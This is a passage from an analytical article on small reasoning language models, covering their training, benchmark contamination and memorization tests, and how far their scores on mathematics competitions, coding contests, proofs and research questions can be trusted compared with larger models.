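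Those 109 billion tokens are the kind of data usually used for instruction tuning. The training procedure doesn't distinguish the two stages either, because both use the same loss.

Other developers mix the stages in different ways. MobileLLM-R1 learned to match the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during mid-training, although distillation is normally part of post-training. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes the two Metis-1.6 models, which were trained on 805 billion tokens of pretraining text and 200 billion tokens of supervised tuning data. The tuning data alone had nearly as many tokens as Limite's whole pretraining run. The larger Metis model, which has 10 billion parameters but uses 1.2 billion for each token, scored 67.5% on the 2025 AIME.

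Small amounts of well-chosen text can also matter a lot late in pretraining. Paradigma trained three copies of the Limite base model on about 6 billion more tokens, less than 3% of the original amount, and then averaged the three. The extra text came from the best pretraining sources and some post-training data. This raised the score on the 2026 AIME from 16.9% to 34.1% with the reasoning marker. The extra training could be called either more pretraining or a first round of tuning, and Paradigma released the averaged model as a base model. The post-training in the table above started from the version without this extra training.

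"Tuning alone" can still mean post-training the weights a developer receives, whatever training produced them. By that definition, VibeThinker shows what tuning alone can do for a well-chosen base model. Limite does not, because its developers designed the pretraining to suit the post-training, and neither does OctoThinker, because Llama needed further pretraining before reinforcement learning worked well.

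Limite's token count leaves out the pretraining behind its teacher, VibeThinker-3B. The teacher started from a Qwen base model, so some of what Qwen learned probably reached Limite through the 5.5 million solutions. Paradigma's estimate of Limite's training compute, about a thirteenth of the figure for the largest Pythia model, also excludes the teacher's training, as well as Limite's own reinforcement learning. Comparing Limite's 237 billion tokens with the trillions used to train other models therefore understates the compute needed to produce it.

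## What a high score does and does not show

Limite 1B and VibeThinker-3B scored about 94% on the 2026 AIME after their developers trained them heavily on similar problems. Some of such a score could come from memorization, if the test problems were in the training data, or the model may be able to solve a type of problem only in its usual form. The score also depends on how much text the model writes per answer. Even a valid score may be weak evidence of ability in other kinds of reasoning.

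### Whether the model has seen the problems

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or near copies, in a model's training data. It happens easily because people post competition problems and solutions online, and developers train on huge collections of web pages. Balunovic and colleagues point out that a developer can also contaminate a result indirectly by using the test to choose settings or to pick which version of a model to release.

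Developers who have the training data can search it for test problems. *QED-Nano* left out all problems from 2025 competitions and used approximate text matching to remove problems that resembled its proof tests. Xu and colleagues discarded training samples that shared runs of words with their tests. These searches find copies but can miss reworded problems. They also cover only the developer's own data. Weibo built VibeThinker-3B from a Qwen base model and could not filter the data Alibaba had used to pretrain that model.

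Researchers without access to a model's training data can still test whether it has memorized a benchmark's problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first part of each problem and let them continue. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

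The table shows how often each model completed a problem word for word from its first 60%, in percent.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two tests came out after the Qwen2.5 models, and neither model could complete any of their problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The comparison with Llama matters because the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess, and even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 when given 80% of the text.

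This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500. All the models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the smaller Qwen2.5 models probably trained on much the same text, though they may have memorized less of it. That weakens some of the comparisons above. Before any tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about 19 times as many MATH-500 problems as Llama-3.2-1B, and part of that lead may be recall. Recall may also explain part of the large gains that Qwen2.5-Math models made on MATH-500 after tuning on ten examples.

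Wu and colleagues also tried to show that contamination explains a strange result in reinforcement learning. Random rewards, which do not depend on whether an answer is right, raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but do not help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, which no model can have seen. Qwen improved steadily on these only when the rewards were correct. They conclude that random rewards help Qwen recall memorised answers.

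The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate memory. The new problems tested long arithmetic instead of competition mathematics and used a different reward, which gave partial credit for close answers. Much of the gain on MATH-500 also came from learning the chat format, which lowers the base model's score before training. Memory can't be Qwen's only advantage, because with correct rewards on the new 5-step and 10-step problems, Qwen beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, and Llama did not.

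### Testing on new competitions

To avoid testing models on problems they have trained on, MathArena runs them on new competitions within hours or a few days of the problems' release. A model that came out before the competition cannot have trained on its problems, and the site marks models that came out later.

Balunovic and colleagues used the 2024 and 2025 AIME to estimate the effect of contamination. They compared each model's scores with those of human entrants at the same percentile, to allow for one exam being harder than the other. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than their 2025 result predicted, often by 10% to 20%. The largest difference, about 40%, was for QwQ-32B-Preview, the model that wrote the long solutions in the experiments on the small model learnability gap. The difference was much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known and so probably less common in training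 data.

Small models also tend to score lower on the 2025 AIME, VibeThinker-1.5B by 6 points and DeepScaleR by 12. Without the human comparison, these drops could just mean that the 2025 exam was harder for models of this kind.

New competitions can also include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. Most were easier problems, and the researchers think they had little effect on the results.

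The 94% scores do not meet MathArena's standard, because the 2026 AIME took place in February and Xu and colleagues published their report on VibeThinker-3B in June. The base model is older than the exam, so any leak must have come through post-training, where the developers filtered for overlap. Limite 1B learned from VibeThinker-3B's solutions and would also have learned any exam material that the filter missed. I know of no sign that either model memorised the exam, but a test on the day of the exam would have been better evidence.

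MathArena has retired the AIME and HMMT. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both, so the exams can no longer separate the best models. They think the exams are now mainly useful for testing smaller models and new training methods.

### Changed problems

Another check is to test a model on new problems that resemble known ones. Two 2024 datasets do this for grade-school mathematics. GSM1k contains newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, and GSM-Symbolic turns GSM8K problems into templates with varying names and numbers. A model that has learned the method should do about as well on these as on the originals. The weakest small models do worse, as the 1-billion-parameter model did in the DURIT experiments.

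Changing the numbers in a competition problem is a weak test because the same solution still works. In the problem about when n(n + 1) is divisible by 30, replacing 30 with 42 changes the answer from 266 to 189, but the method stays the same. Keeping 30 and replacing n(n + 1) with n(n + 2) changes the method too. One of two consecutive integers is always even, so the original solution could ignore divisibility by 2. But n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd, so n has to be even for the product to be divisible by 2, and only 133 values up to 1000 work. A solver who keeps the old argument and adjusts only the remainders for 3 and 5 gets 266 again.

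The hard version of MATH-Perturb, from 2025, has 279 problems that look like the originals but need a different solution. Munjal and colleagues compared models' pass@20 on MATH-500 and on this hard version. The instruction-tuned version of Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, fell from 94.2% on MATH-500 to 76.3% on the hard version, and Llama-3-70B fell from 59.8% to 22.2%.

These drops overstate the effect of memorised methods. MATH-Perturb alters problems from the hardest level of MATH, while MATH-500 covers all five levels, so even a model with no memorised solutions would score lower on MATH-Perturb. The fair comparison is with scores on the original versions of the same 279 problems. Both models are also far larger than VibeThinker-3B, so the figures don't show how much a small model like it would lose.

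Another limit of altered problems, which Balunovic and colleagues mention, is that they still depend on the same ideas as the originals, so a model that has seen the originals keeps some advantage. New competitions reduce this advantage because their problems need new approaches, but they offer only about 30 problems at a time.

### One solution or many

VibeThinker-3B has two scores on the 2026 AIME. The first, 94.3%, is an average over single attempts, so it estimates how well the model does when a user asks once. The second, 97.1%, comes from the claim-checking procedure described above, which picks an answer from 32 solutions by weighted vote. The procedure raises the average from 28.3 to 29.1 problems out of 30. Sebastian Raschka recommends keeping the higher score separate from the single-attempt score.

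With claim checks, an answer can win even if it would lose a simple vote. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions reach the same wrong answer, 8 reach the right one, and the other 4 all differ. If three of five claims pass in each of the 20 wrong solutions, each solution has a weight of 0.6⁵ = 0.078, and together they weigh 1.6. If every claim in the 8 right solutions passes, they weigh 8 and win. This only works if the model is better at spotting a false claim than at avoiding one. The gains were larger on tests where VibeThinker-3B had more room to improve. Its score rose from 91.4% to 96.7% on the 2025 AIME and from 93.8% to 99.2% on BruMO, a tournament at Brown University.

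Generating many samples also removes the small model's advantage in computation. The computation needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for it, so 32 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one solution of the same length from a model that uses 96 billion parameters per token, before counting the claim checks. The much larger GLM 5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters per token, and it scored 99.2% on the 2026 AIME, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The small model still needs far less memory, so it can run on a laptop.

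The 97.1% score is still a fairer measure than pass@k, because the procedure chooses one answer without the answer key and a user could do the same.

Even single-attempt scores depend on the set-up. Dekoninck and colleagues describe several cases in which an evaluation made a model look worse than it was:

- Early online services for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models ignored the reasoning-effort setting and always ran at medium, so MathArena ran the model itself.
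- DeepSeek V3.2 went from 25% to 50% on the programming problems of Project Euler when the limit on tool calls rose from 20 to 200.
- The instruction "think step by step" made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early, and its score improved when they removed the phrase.

VibeThinker-3B's lead of two or three points over a rival tested in a different set-up therefore means little, especially on 30 problems.

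### Coding contests and science questions

The best evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve problems it has not seen comes from programming. Xu and colleagues tested it on eight contests that the website LeetCode held between April 25 and May 31, 2026, the last about two weeks before the report came out. Each contest has four problems, and the model wrote four separate Python programs for each problem. A program counted only if it passed all the hidden tests on its first submission. Of VibeThinker-3B's 128 programs, 123 passed, compared with 124 for Gemini 3 Flash, 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6.

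The 128 programs cover only 32 problems, so differences of a few programs between models are not meaningful. Four of VibeThinker's five failures came in one contest, where seven other models also passed exactly 12 of 16. All eight models probably failed the same hard problem on every attempt. Still, a model that had only memorised old problems would not get 96% on new ones.

The contests test only a narrow part of programming, though. According to Raschka, the developers did not train the model to call tools or work as a programming agent, so its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is not evidence that it would do better on larger software projects.

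The table shows scores, in percent, on two other programming tests and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OJBench contains harder programming problems than LiveCodeBench. All the figures are from Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
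| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 21 | 61.0 | – | 71.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 120 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |

VibeThinker-3B matches DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME and LiveCodeBench but trails it by 12 points on GPQA-Diamond. The 32-solution procedure raises VibeThinker-3B's GPQA-Diamond score only to 72.9%, while the eight large models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, score between 87% and 93.5%.

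### Whether reasoning takes fewer parameters than knowledge

Xu and colleagues explain this pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that solving a problem with a checkable answer is mostly a matter of searching, respecting constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. A small network can hold these procedures because the same few work on many problems. Facts have much less in common with one another, so storing more of them takes more parameters. If the hypothesis is right, good training can make a small model as good as a large one at mathematics and coding, but not in fields that depend on broad knowledge.

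This fits well with the scores for VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 and with the finding that knowledge bottlenecks are more common in science than in mathematics.

Size does not fully explain VibeThinker-3B's weakness in science. Qwen3.5-4B, with only a billion more parameters, beats it by 6 points on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS-20B, with seven times as many parameters as VibeThinker, beats it by 1.3. Some of the weakness must therefore come from VibeThinker's training, which began with a base model for programming.

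Size still matters for competition mathematics, since NVIDIA's distilled models scored much higher at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. VibeThinker-3B shows that a better method can make up for much of that difference, but its developers never applied their method to a larger model.

Experiments with hints are the most direct test of whether small models lack only facts. Lee and colleagues found that hints generally helped larger models more, whereas small models should gain at least as much from being given a missing fact if facts were all they lacked. Using a fact seems to take some ability that grows with size, at least in the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models they tested.

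Mathematics also requires a good deal of knowledge. Knowing which strategy suits a problem comes partly from having seen many problems. On questions from recent research papers, Limite 1B scored less than half as high as GLM 5.2.

I think the hypothesis is roughly right for competitions but wrong as a general claim about mathematics. The AIME draws on a few areas of school mathematics, and a few million worked solutions can cover most of the standard techniques. Research mathematics is not limited to those areas or techniques.

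### Writing proofs

The AIME checks only the final answer, so a model can score well with flawed arguments. Proof competitions also grade the argument. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an ordinary small reasoning model, scored 79.0% on the 2026 AIME but 20.4% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad problems that ask for proofs. The IMO-ProofBench problems are also harder, but an experienced evaluator who read the model's work found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, which checking only the final answer would not catch.

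*QED-Nano* describes how its developers trained that model to write proofs. After supervised tuning on another model's proofs, they used reinforcement learning on olympiad problems with a different kind of reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with points for intermediate results and deductions for typical mistakes, and GPT-OSS-20B graded each proof from 0 to 7. The model also learned to work in rounds, writing part of a solution, summarising its progress and continuing from the summary. This let it work on one problem for much longer than a single training text allowed.

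The table's first two columns show average grades as a percentage of full marks, and the third shows the share of correct final answers.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| QED-Nano after supervised tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| QED-Nano | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano, combining many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
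| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

Supervised tuning produced nearly all the gain on IMO-ProofBench, while reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench and 10 on the final-answer test. Training on proofs also improved final answers, which is encouraging because the developers did not train on answer-only questions.

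QED-Nano's score in the fourth row also took a lot of computation. In a single pass, the model writes about 94,000 tokens per problem. To reach 56.9%, it writes several solutions in parallel, summarises them and tries again, which takes about 2 million tokens, or 22 times as many. Alternating between writing proofs and checking them took 1.6 million tokens and reached 54.0%. The developers estimate that even the most expensive version costs at most a third as much to run as Gemini 3 Pro.

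Gemini 3 Pro also graded the proofs, including its own, so the grades warrant some caution. The human evaluator agreed with its grades on most problems in a sample but found them occasionally too generous. They disagreed seriously on one solution, a long calculation for a 2025 olympiad problem, in which the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps.

Larger models have since scored much higher on similar problems. GPT-5.5 earned 98.2% of the marks on the 2026 US olympiad, after human review, according to Dekoninck and colleagues. On the 2025 olympiad, the best model available before the contest scored just under 5%.

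### Research problems

The largest models now lead most clearly on research mathematics. MathArena builds a new set of questions from recent papers each month and retires each set after three months. Many of the questions are about conjectures or open questions that the papers settle. On the October 2026 set, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.4% correctly, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, answered 45.7%.

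Dekoninck and colleagues tried to improve a small model on research questions. They generated nearly 6,000 questions from older papers, had the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B answer them, and tuned Qwen3.5-2B on the answers. The small model gained 2.8 points on the research questions and 10.6 points on a test of telling true mathematical claims from false ones. The training set was tiny compared with the millions of solutions used to train the best small competition models, so the result does not show how far this approach could go.

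A test in October asked for complete proofs. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and allowed each system 24 hours without human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that calls GPT-6 Astra many times and checks its work, solved 9 for $1,888.

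The results list no small model among the entrants, but the open-weight entrant gives some idea of how far small models are from solving these problems. It used Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly a thousand times as many as VibeThinker-3B. It cost about $2,000 and solved none of the ten problems, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.
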